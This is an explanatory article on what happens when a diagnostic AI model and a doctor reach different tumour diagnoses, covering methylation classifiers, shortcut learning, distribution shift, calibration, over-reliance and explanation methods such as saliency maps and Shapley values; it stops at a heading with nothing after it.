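# Explaining and correcting AI diagnoses when the model and the expert disagree

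## When a model and an expert reach different diagnoses

A diagnostic model is a computer program that learns from past cases with known diagnoses and proposes a diagnosis for a new one. Usually a doctor reviews the same case and is responsible for the final report. The two often agree, but when they do not, someone has to find out which diagnosis is wrong and what that means for the patient and perhaps for the model.

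*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple hypothetical example in which the AI predicts tumour type 1 and the doctor diagnoses tumour type 3. The example appears only in a parenthesis near the end. According to the paper, a human-AI team needs more than it normally does when its members disagree in this way. The paper grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and its 25 authors come from AI and cognitive science. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2025.

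Ilievski and colleagues argue that a team normally needs agreement on outputs. A doctor and a model can both reach "type 1" through quite different reasoning, and nobody has to reconcile the reasoning as long as the answers fit the doctor's categories. When the two disagree, the doctor cannot tell from the labels alone where their readings diverge, so Ilievski and colleagues call for correcting the process through concepts and relations. A concept here could be a named finding in the tissue, and a relation could be how that finding bears on another. The doctor could then object to one finding instead of the whole answer.

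This is a proposal from a perspective paper, which does not test such a mechanism. Its illustrations come from outside medicine: language games, in which two parties settle a meaning by using it with each other, and physics-informed models that refine predictions about hidden objects. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) has since described what this kind of repair might involve. In its main example, someone asks for a poster that appeals to a five-year-old. One party takes this to mean less text and bolder shapes, while the other takes it to mean bright colours and cartoons. The two may consider different attributes, give the same attribute different values, relate the attributes differently or rank them differently. In the tumour case, this could mean that the model did not use a finding the doctor relied on, or that both used it but gave it different weight. This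 framework is also theoretical, and its examples come from teaching materials, coding and essay writing. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a user study of a narrower version, in which participants who could correct a model's predicted concepts ended up agreeing with its final label more often. That is a modest result on its own, since the participant and the model can also agree on a wrong label.

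The argument's other claim, that matching outputs usually suffice, is also open to doubt. A model can reach the right diagnosis through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it, and its output will look fine until that feature is missing. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that collaborators can use the same word but attach different attributes to it, which hides the difference. Ilievski and colleagues themselves report that human-AI teams in many domains still do worse than the better of the two working alone. Closer alignment may also help before any dispute arises. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), neural networks with added human knowledge came closer to human judgements and also performed better on unfamiliar data.

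### What each side carries over from past cases

The model and the expert reach different diagnoses because they generalise differently, meaning that they apply past cases to a new one in different ways. The word "generalisation" causes confusion between fields. In *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, Nienhaus quotes Benjamin Paaßen, one of the 25 authors, as saying that it "means completely different things for AI and humans".

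The paper distinguishes three senses of generalisation. As a process, it is the construction of a general concept or rule from examples, as when a pathologist learns over years at the microscope or a model is trained. As a product, it is the result of that process, such as a category, a written rule, a typical example or a probability distribution. As an operator, it is the use of that product on a new case, for instance a new biopsy.

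When "type 1" appears on the screen, the doctor sees only the operator at work, but a mistake may have an earlier cause. The training data may have included hardly any type 3 tumours, the resulting rule may rely on something irrelevant, or both may be sound but not cover this biopsy. According to Ilievski and colleagues, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can recombine or apply to new situations by analogy, while statistical models learn patterns and probability distributions that fail on cases too far from the training data. The main theories of machine generalisation assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and they offer no general guarantee when the two distributions differ, which is called distribution shift.

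How much of this a person can look into depends on the type of model, and the paper sorts these into three families.

Statistical methods, including deep learning, infer a model of a whole population from a sample. Training searches for the function f that minimizes the average loss over the n training cases, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a case, yᵢ is its known diagnosis and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Nobody can compute the loss over all future patients, so this average serves as an estimate, which is systematically too low. These methods handle complex data and very large data sets well, but the resulting model is typically a black box. A doctor can see its inputs and outputs, and can ask for a post hoc explanation, which another method produces after the prediction.

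Knowledge-informed methods start from an explicit theory, such as a causal model or a set of rules, and search the data for evidence of it. A person can read the theory and predict how the model will treat a new case. But someone has to be able to write the theory down, and linking its terms to raw pixels is hard.

Instance-based methods store past cases and compare each new case with them. The best-known example, nearest-neighbour classification, assigns the label of the most similar stored cases. A doctor can look at the neighbours behind an individual decision, but they don't show how the whole model behaves. Both the diagnosis and its explanation depend on whether the model's measure of similarity reflects medically relevant features.

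In the property-by-property scoring, only the knowledge-informed family gets credit for explainable predictions. There are no partial marks, which seems a little harsh on instance-based methods, given the paper's discussion of inspecting single decisions. Only instance-based methods get credit for robustness to noise and to shifted data.

All of these can err in two directions. A model overgeneralises when it makes a confident false prediction because it ignores a difference that matters. For example, a model that has learned type 1 tumours well may report type 1 when shown a type 3 tumour that looks similar. A model undergeneralises when an irrelevant change, such as a different camera or slightly different light, considerably alters its behaviour. A second photograph of the same lesion can expose undergeneralisation, but not overgeneralisation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical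 safety* describes how a usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of malignancy in an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician may not question it. People overgeneralise too, and Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as the human example.

### Who is wrong

The tumour example doesn't show who is mistaken. The model or the doctor may be right, or the tumour may really be type 2, in which case both are wrong. The reference standard (the test, follow-up or panel verdict that counts as the true diagnosis) may also be uncertain.

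*DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compares a classifier's diagnoses of brain tumours with those of pathologists. The classifier reads DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA that partly reflects the kind of cell from which a tumour grew. It consists of 10,000 decision trees trained on 2,801 reference samples, and each tree votes for one of 91 classes. A calibration step turns the votes into probabilities, and the researchers accepted a class only if its probability was at least 0.9. They ran the classifier on 1,104 tumours, and pathologists diagnosed the same tumours in the standard way without seeing its results.

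| Outcome | Tumours |
|---|---|
| Classifier and pathologist agreed | 838 |
| They disagreed, and reassessment changed the diagnosis to the classifier's class | 129 |
| They disagreed, and reassessment did not resolve it | 10 |
| No class reached 0.9 | 127 |

The reassessment involved re-examining the tissue and running further molecular tests. The result mattered for patients because the tumour's grade changed in 92 of the 129 revised cases, going up in 53 and down in 39.

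The classifier's 129 to 10 advantage over the pathologists came from a series with unusually many rare and difficult tumours referred by other hospitals, and the classifier used evidence that cannot be seen under a microscope. The reassessment covered only the disagreements, so an error shared by pathologist and classifier could have gone unnoticed among the 838 cases where they agreed. At five outside centres, the method led to a new diagnosis in 50 of 401 cases, with rates ranging from 6% to 25% by centre. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* covers 240 consecutive children in Sweden, who were not selected for difficult tumours. The classifier assigned 78% of their tumours to a class, and its answer agreed with the pathologist's in 69% of cases. Disagreements can also cluster in particular tumour types. In *Use of DNA Methylation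 Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool*, a study of 182 childhood tumours, the notable discrepancies included nine gangliogliomas and six tumours initially diagnosed as embryonal.

In the ten cases they described as unresolved, Capper and colleagues still kept the pathologist's diagnosis by default and labelled the classifier's result a "misleading profile". *The central nervous system tumor methylation classifier changes neuro-oncology practice* covers 55 tumours whose diagnosis two senior neuropathologists could not agree was certain. Methylation profiling brought a clinically relevant change in 46 of them. If the experts were unsure beforehand, their first opinion is a poor standard for judging the model.

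Sometimes the model and the expert are choosing from different lists of diagnoses, so "type 1" and "type 3" may belong to different classifications. Of the 82 tumour classes that Capper and colleagues defined, 11 cut across the boundaries of the World Health Organization's classification and five were missing from it. Of the 127 tumours that matched none of the classes, two, both from girls, shared a genetic alteration on chromosome 6 that no other tumour in the study had. The researchers thought these two were probably a new type of tumour. If so, a doctor and a model that each had to choose from the existing lists would both have been wrong.

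A disagreement can also be smaller than it looks. *Modeling Expert AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (2026) compares AI output with physicians' validated versions, covering both the first diagnosis and the differential, the list of candidate diagnoses. When the first diagnoses differed, the lists often overlapped substantially. Type 3 may have been second on the model's list, in which case the model and the expert disagree about ranking.

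### Three tasks under the name of correction

People use "correction" for at least three tasks: noticing that a prediction is wrong, fixing the current patient's diagnosis, and changing the model so that it does not make the same mistake on the next patient.

Success at recognizing a wrong diagnosis, finding the right one or correcting the model does not ensure success at the other two. A doctor may see that "type 1" cannot be right and still not know what the tumour is. When the pathologists in the brain tumour series revised 129 diagnoses, they changed the patients' records but not the classifier's 10,000 trees. Retraining usually comes too late for the patient whose case prompted it. It also affects all later patients, so changing a model because of a confirmed error requires stronger evidence than changing one patient's treatment plan.

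Disagreement with a model helps doctors catch some errors, provided they have formed an opinion before seeing the model's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists worked in this order. After reading the AI's suggestions, each corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses, leaving more than half uncorrected. The study compares this correction rate with a misleading rate, the share of initially right diagnoses that the physician wrongly changed after the advice.

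### Following the model too often or too seldom

Suppose a model advises doctors on 100 cases and is wrong in 20. The doctors follow its advice in 8 of those 20, so their rate of over-reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, is 40%. They reject its advice in 8 of the 80 cases where it is right, so their rate of under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, is 10%. The doctors make 8 bad decisions of each kind, but the over-reliance rate is four times as high because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong.

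If the doctors find the correct diagnosis every time they reject wrong advice, the team gets 84 cases right (72 plus 12), compared with 80 for the model alone. This is the best case, because a doctor who correctly rejects "type 1" may still choose another wrong diagnosis.

The rate at which doctors follow the model shows little of this. The doctors in the example followed it in 80 cases out of 100. They could also have reached 80 by following all the right advice and none of the wrong, for a score of 100, or by following all 20 wrong answers and 60 right ones, for a score of 60. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a model is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

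A display that reduces under-reliance on an AI can also increase over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The more detailed display raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Under-reliance fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, but over-reliance rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Participants followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. A team might well prefer the plainer display if the AI's rare errors could be fatal.

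Whether clinicians more often follow wrong advice or dismiss correct advice seems to depend on the clinician and the setting. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which beginners were more likely to follow wrong advice, because they are worse at spotting mistakes, while experienced clinicians were more at risk of dismissing good advice. It also cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which dismissing correct advice was more common and more consequential than following wrong advice.

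Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. It is only one cause of over-reliance, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Some of the 8 doctors' decisions that followed wrong advice in the example may have concerned tumours that looked like type 1. A doctor shows automation bias when they see the signs of type 3 but sign off type 1 because the model proposed it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and covers two kinds of error: following a wrong recommendation (commission) and missing a problem because the system gave no warning (omission).

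*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on how computer alerts affect prescribing errors. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group that had no alerts. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, hospitals can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably remove it, and heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time make it more likely.

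Counting acceptances also has a weakness, because a doctor who accepts "type 1" may already have thought so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that accept-or-reject measures cannot separate such independent agreement from reliance. Some studies therefore record a first opinion before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This definition is narrower than the one in the 100 cases above, so two papers can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. The paper draws no conclusion about reliance when the first opinion matches the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found the measures still fragmented.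 Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants.

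## How a model arrives at the wrong tumour type

A doctor who knows how a model produced "type 1" can better judge when to distrust it. Most image-based tumour classifiers follow similar steps. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model for predicting central nervous system* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in detail. Hetairos predicts 102 subtypes of brain and spinal cord tumour from tissue slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the routine pink and purple stain.

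### From the slide to a type

A scanned slide is too large to process in one step, so Hetairos cuts it into squares about 0.13 mm wide. A pretrained network turns each square into 1,536 numbers, called features. This network is a foundation model, meaning it learned general visual patterns from a very large collection of slides and can serve many tasks. A second network learns which squares are informative and combines their features into a summary of the slide, to which the patient's age and the tumour's location can be added. A final network converts the summary into a probability for each of the 102 subtypes.

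Classifiers usually compute such probabilities with the softmax function. The last layer gives each type i a raw score zᵢ, and softmax turns it into pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for types 1, 2 and 3 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 become the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Even if the low scores meant the slide resembled none of the three types, the doctor would still see "type 1, 67%". Because the probabilities have to add up to 100% over a fixed list of types, any image gets a tumour type, even one that doesn't show tissue.

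On slides held back from training, Hetairos's top-ranked subtype matched the reference standard, a DNA methylation test, in 75% of cases, and the correct subtype was among its top three in 87%.

### Shortcuts

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models relied on confounding features instead of lung disease and failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches in Classification* lists some of these shortcuts: left and right body-side markers, annotations and image borders. If the infected patients' images come from one hospital and the other images from another, a hospital's style of marking predicts the label very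 well, and training does not favour features of the lungs over these marks. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data cannot by itself rule out a shortcut, because the outside images may contain it too.

Skin images have similar problems. *DermArtifactDB*, a data set for labelling artefacts in magnified skin photographs, includes blue or black ink, ruler lines and coloured adhesive patches. A dermatologist may mark or measure a lesion because it looks suspicious, which links the ink to the diagnosis. An expert can see ink or a ruler at once, but still has to consider that it may have influenced the model's answer.

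A laboratory's effect on the slides it prepares is much harder to see. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and counted how many shared the patch's cancer type and how many came from its centre. They then divided the first total by the second, over all patches. This ratio, the robustness index, was above 1 only for Virchow2 (1.2), and was 0.74 for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

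De Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they could also trace the wrong answers back to the neighbouring patches that led to them. For this test they chose breast and colon cancer, which had data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did, so the classifier was in effect matching patches by laboratory.

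These results came from single patches and a deliberately simple classifier, so a full diagnostic system may do better. But *HERO* (2026) points out that any model built on such features inherits the information about centre, scanner and stain. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 foundation models by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the features did not remove the drop in performance across centres. To recognise this shortcut, a pathologist would have to see which stored cases the model treats as similar and where they came from. Similar-rated cases from the same laboratory but with different tissue would be a strong hint.

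### New scanners, stains and patients

A model can also fail on new cases because of distribution shift, even if nothing in its training data was misleading. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 soft tissue tumours, including sarcomas and tumours that resemble them. All training slides came from one London hospital and one type of scanner. They then tested the classifiers on 280 slides from the same hospital and 813 slides from many laboratories, all scanned with the same type of scanner. Six classifiers used foundation models, and ResNet50, an older kind of network, served as a comparison.

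| Model | Accuracy, same hospital | Accuracy, many laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| TITAN | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Virchow | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Google Path Foundation | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| PRISM | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

These averages cover 14 diagnoses, and accuracy varied widely among them. The classifiers remained accurate for synovial sarcoma and desmoid fibromatosis but did worst on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma. The second set of slides also came from different patients, whose tumours may have been harder to classify, so staining may not explain the whole drop. It probably explains a good part of it, since adding just 121 of the varied slides to the training set significantly improved four of the seven classifiers. In a separate experiment, Chai and colleagues scanned the same slides on three scanners. Several classifiers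 did worse when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while TITAN and UNI-v2 remained fairly stable.

A model's accuracy on slides like those it was trained on is a poor guide to its stability when the stain changes. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* found only a weak, slightly negative relationship between performance and stability.

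Radiology has the same difficulty. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on another. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients can also differ between hospitals. Hetairos's accuracy fell from 75% to 68% at outside hospitals, which had different mixtures of tumours because they specialise in different areas.

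An expert may notice an unusual colour on the slide but dismiss it, because the human eye adjusts easily to such differences. It would be more useful to know the laboratory and scanner used, the patient's age group and the model's past accuracy on similar cases. The laboratory could also stain a neighbouring section by the method used for the training slides. If the model gives a different answer for the new slide, the preparation probably influenced the original one.

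### Missing types and wrong labels

*Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* describes a 2020 classifier for use during brain surgery that covered the 13 most common diagnoses and reached 93.1% accuracy in a prospective trial. It could not name any other diagnosis, however clear the tissue was. Hetairos covers 102 subtypes, but Jin and colleagues made that list by combining 184 methylation classes, partly because some classes were very rare.

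The training images can also lack some forms of a tumour type that is on the model's list. According to *Digital Dermatology*, the training images for melanoma should cover as many of its forms as possible, including acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, soles or under the nails, and amelanotic ones, which have little or no pigment. A model trained only on dark melanomas may miss a pink one, even though melanoma is on its list. The expert can suspect that something is missing when none of the model's proposed types would explain a finding. The doctor also needs to see the full list of types the model can choose from, because "type 1, 91%" does not show whether type 3 was an option.

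Wrong training labels are harder to detect, because the model may be doing exactly what it learned to do. A model trained on the pathologists' original diagnoses in the brain tumour series described above would have had about 12% of its labels wrong by the later standard. Molecular labels can also be wrong. Hetairos learned from the output of a methylation classifier, so any error in that output became a training target. Jin and colleagues compared Hetairos and the classifier with final diagnoses based on several kinds of evidence, and found the two about equally accurate in cases with low methylation scores.

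Labels can also become outdated. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification of these tumours adopted definitions based on methylation, and some types now require molecular tests. A model trained under older rules may give an answer that was correct when its training cases were labelled. No feature on the slide would show this, so the expert needs to know which edition of the classification the labels follow and which tests they were based on. If several experts kept disagreeing with the model about the same type in the same direction, that would also be a reason to suspect outdated labels.

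### Types that look alike

Some tumours look too similar to distinguish reliably from an image. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, often resembles lymphoma of the central nervous system on routine MRI. In *MRI Deep Learning for Differentiating Glioblastoma, IDH Wild-type from Central Nervous System*, a model for distinguishing glioblastoma from the main type of this lymphoma reached an AUC of 0.84 on a prospective test set. *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model and biological correlates in brain glioblastoma-lymphoma differentiation* reports an AUC of 0.98 on external data for a model that also used the tumour's location in the brain. The two studies used different patients, so location may not explain all of the difference.

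When two tumour types look alike, a model may favour the more common one. *Intra-axial primary brain tumor differentiation* tested older language models on written MRI reports. GPT-4's first choice was right for 98.7% of glioblastomas and for none of the lymphomas. Lymphoma was among its top three choices for 90.9% of the lymphoma patients, but a doctor who saw only the first choice would not have known that.

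In internal validation, half of the errors that Hetairos made with more than 50% confidence were within the right superfamily, a group of related tumours. These errors can still matter to the patient. Across the subtypes Hetairos assigned for medulloblastoma, a brain tumour that mostly affects children, three-year survival ranged from 58% to 100%. The expert would have to recognise that the visible findings fit both types, in which case another test is more useful than re-examining the slide. Five neuropathologists who had only the stained slides chose the right subtype in 30% of cases on average, compared with 68% for Hetairos.

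### Warning signals and confident errors

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the most likely tumour type for each of 100 patients. If the model is calibrated, about 90 of these diagnoses are right. If only 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. But even if the model is calibrated, about ten patients have a wrong diagnosis, and the expert can't tell which ones from the probability, because it is 90% for all 100.

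Jin and colleagues tested Hetairos prospectively on 210 tumours that needed molecular testing, running the program alongside routine diagnosis without showing the neuropathologists its output. They counted a probability above 50% as high confidence.

| Hetairos's confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 13 |
| Low | 35 | 42 |

The confidence score was useful, but 13 of the 55 errors, nearly a quarter, had high confidence, so a doctor who checked only the low-confidence cases would have missed them.

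Calibration can also fail when the cases change. Hetairos held up well at outside hospitals, where the share of low-confidence cases rose from 30% to 45% and its high-confidence answers remained 87% accurate, though this doesn't guarantee the same at the next hospital. Shortcuts are a harder problem, because a COVID-19 model that relies on side markers can be perfectly calibrated wherever those markers predict the disease.

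Another signal is the distance between a new case and the training data, which is one kind of out-of-distribution score. The program computes the new slide's features, finds the closest training cases and raises a warning if they are too far away. The developers might set the limit so that 99% of ordinary test cases fall within it. The score is useful only if distance reflects medically relevant differences. In the feature spaces that de Jong and colleagues examined, a familiar tumour could look distant if it came from a new laboratory, and an unfamiliar one could look close if the laboratory was known.

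Developers can also train several models, known as an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. *Spatially identifying regions of tumor recurrence in patients with suspected recurrent glioma* used an ensemble to distinguish returning brain tumours from the effects of treatment. For recurrent tumour, higher uncertainty scores were linked to wrong predictions. For tissue without recurrence, however, one of the scores tended to be higher when the prediction was right. The researchers suspect this was because they had too few samples of this tissue. An uncertainty score that helps identify errors in one diagnosis may therefore be misleading for another.

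A "no match" output lets the program decline to choose a type. Softmax doesn't provide this option, so developers have to add it, most simply by setting a minimum probability, as in the methylation classifier discussed earlier. In the prospective test of Hetairos, a 50% minimum would have withheld 42 wrong diagnoses and 35 right ones. Such a rule also tends to reject rare types. The 12 subtypes with the lowest average confidence, all below 25%, each had fewer than 20 training cases. "No match" can mean a new tumour, a rare one or a poorly prepared slide.

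None of these signals reliably detects confident errors, because they usually draw on the same features as the diagnosis. If those features place a type 3 tumour among the type 1 cases, the probability is high, the distance is small and nothing triggers a refusal. The doctor's judgement does not depend on the model's features, so a disagreement can expose an error that the signals miss. This works only if the doctor and the model tend to make different mistakes.

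### Comparing human and machine errors

Error consistency measures whether two decision-makers are wrong on the same cases more often than expected by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a doctor in 850. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong in 71% of cases (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15). If the observed figure is 75%, error consistency is (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean that they always erred on the same cases, and 0 would mean that their errors overlapped as much as expected by chance.

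This measure ignores what the wrong answers were, so *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two others. Misclassification agreement measures how often the model and the doctor chose the same wrong type in the cases both got wrong, corrected for chance. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, both are wrong in 50 cases. If they name the same wrong type in 30 of them and chance would produce 20, misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.33. In clinical use, comparing their answers would not reveal those 30 errors, because the two would agree.

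The other measure, class-level error similarity, works even when the model and the doctors have judged different cases. For each true type, it compares how their wrong answers are spread over the other types. For example, a model might usually mistake type 3 for type 1, while doctors usually mistake it for type 2. Xu and colleagues compare the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. They weight each type's divergence by its number of errors, add these up to get a total distance D, and report 1 / (1 + D). Since the weights are raw counts, D tends to grow with the number of errors, which makes scores from data sets of different sizes hard to compare.

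Xu and colleagues applied the three measures to people and image classifiers, using distorted pictures of everyday objects. Errors were most similar between two models, less similar between two people, and least similar between a person and a model. They see this difference between people and models as a concern for trust in the models, but it may be an advantage for catching errors, because a doctor is less likely to repeat the model's mistake. Their data were not medical, though. Error consistency can also be misleading when both sides are often wrong, and misclassification agreement becomes unreliable when they are rarely wrong together, as may happen with good diagnosticians and a good model.

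Some researchers have tried to make models judge more like people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, used a task in which a person or model picks the odd one out of three images. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

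The researchers started with 4.7 million human answers about images of 1,854 objects. They adjusted the features of a large vision model so that its choices and uncertainty more closely matched people's. They then used this "teacher" to label about ten million new sets of three images, and trained other models on those labels. They needed this extra step because, as Lampinen and Greff explain, large models trained directly on so few images quickly overfit and lose earlier skills.

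For broad distinctions, such as whether a picture shows an animal, the original models agreed with the majority human choice in 36% to 57% of cases. After training, agreement rose to between 66% and 69%, above the 62% agreement among people. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's response times on these distinctions also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The adjusted models did better on test images from subgroups that were absent from training, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. When learning a category from a single example, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

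The study used everyday images and mostly familiar distinctions. A pathologist's sense of which tumours are alike is more specialised, and it varies from one pathologist to another. The researchers caution that human judgement has flaws, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. They did not test whether the adjusted models repeat more human mistakes. If they do, a diagnostic model trained this way might be wrong less often, but its remaining errors could be harder for a doctor to notice.

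## Explanations by highlighted evidence, similar cases and counterfactuals

When the model classifies a tumour as type 1 and the doctor thinks it is type 3, the doctor may want to know what the model based its prediction on. An explanation is anything the program shows, besides the prediction itself, that is meant to help the doctor understand why the model made it. The program might highlight parts of the slide, display similar tumours from the training data, or show how the slide would have to change for the model to predict type 3.

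An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the output, and plausible if it matches what a doctor would expect. A heatmap centred on the tumour looks plausible even if the model relied on the laboratory's stain. Few researchers check whether explanations are faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 387 studies that used explanation methods. It found an explanation but no evaluation of it in 280 studies, and an evaluation in only 17. The classification was based mainly on abstracts and other indexed information, so it may have missed some evaluations.

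### Highlighted evidence

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S₁ is the model's raw score for type 1 and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E(x) = ∂S₁/∂x

Each value in the map is the rate at which the type 1 score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a model with two pixels and the score S₁ = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map is (3, 0.5), so brightening the first pixel raises the score six times as much as brightening the second by the same amount. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient describes how the score changes only for images almost identical to this one. If a feature has already pushed the score as high as it will go, changing the feature slightly doesn't affect the score, and the feature looks unimportant.

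Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that try to fix this. Integrated gradients, for example, starts from a baseline image x̄ in which the features are absent, such as a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S₁(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map that uses patterns the network has detected instead of single pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of grids, and each grid Aₖ records where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly each pattern affects the type 1 score, by averaging the gradient over the H × W cells of its grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and removes negative values:

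αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂S₁/∂Aₖ(u,v)

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v))

Suppose pattern A has a weight of 2 and pattern B a weight of −1. A cell with 0.8 of A and 0.3 of B gets a value of 1.3 and is highlighted. A cell with 0.1 of A and 0.9 of B gets −0.7, which the method replaces with zero. The second cell contains evidence against type 1, possibly the finding that made the doctor think of type 3, but on the map it looks the same as empty background. A doctor who disagrees with the model should therefore ask for the type 3 map as well.

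Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are n regions of the image, and v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. The value of region i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and the model gives type 1 a probability of 20% when both are hidden, 50% when only A is visible, 30% when only B is visible, and 90% when both are visible. Region A adds 30 percentage points if it is revealed first and 60 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 45. Region B adds 10 or 40, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the whole rise from 20% to 90%.

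With 20 regions there are over a million sets to try, so programs estimate the values from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates. It was the main method in 48% of the ultrasound studies that Shi and colleagues classified, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM and related methods. Another method, LIME, hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both SHAP and LIME depend on what the program puts in place of a hidden region, because the model may respond to a black square, for example, as if it were a feature of the image.

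All these maps can show that the model relied on the wrong part of an image. If the heat is on a ruler or a fold in the tissue, the doctor has a reason to doubt "type 1". But a map doesn't show how the model interpreted the region. If the heat is on a cluster of cells, the model may have used the shape of the nuclei, the density of the cells or the shade of pink, and the doctor will probably assume it used whichever of these a pathologist would. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, add that heatmaps cannot express how features are arranged, for instance that one structure surrounds another. When the doctor and the model use the same cells but interpret them differently, the map will look right to the doctor.

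### Testing whether the maps are faithful

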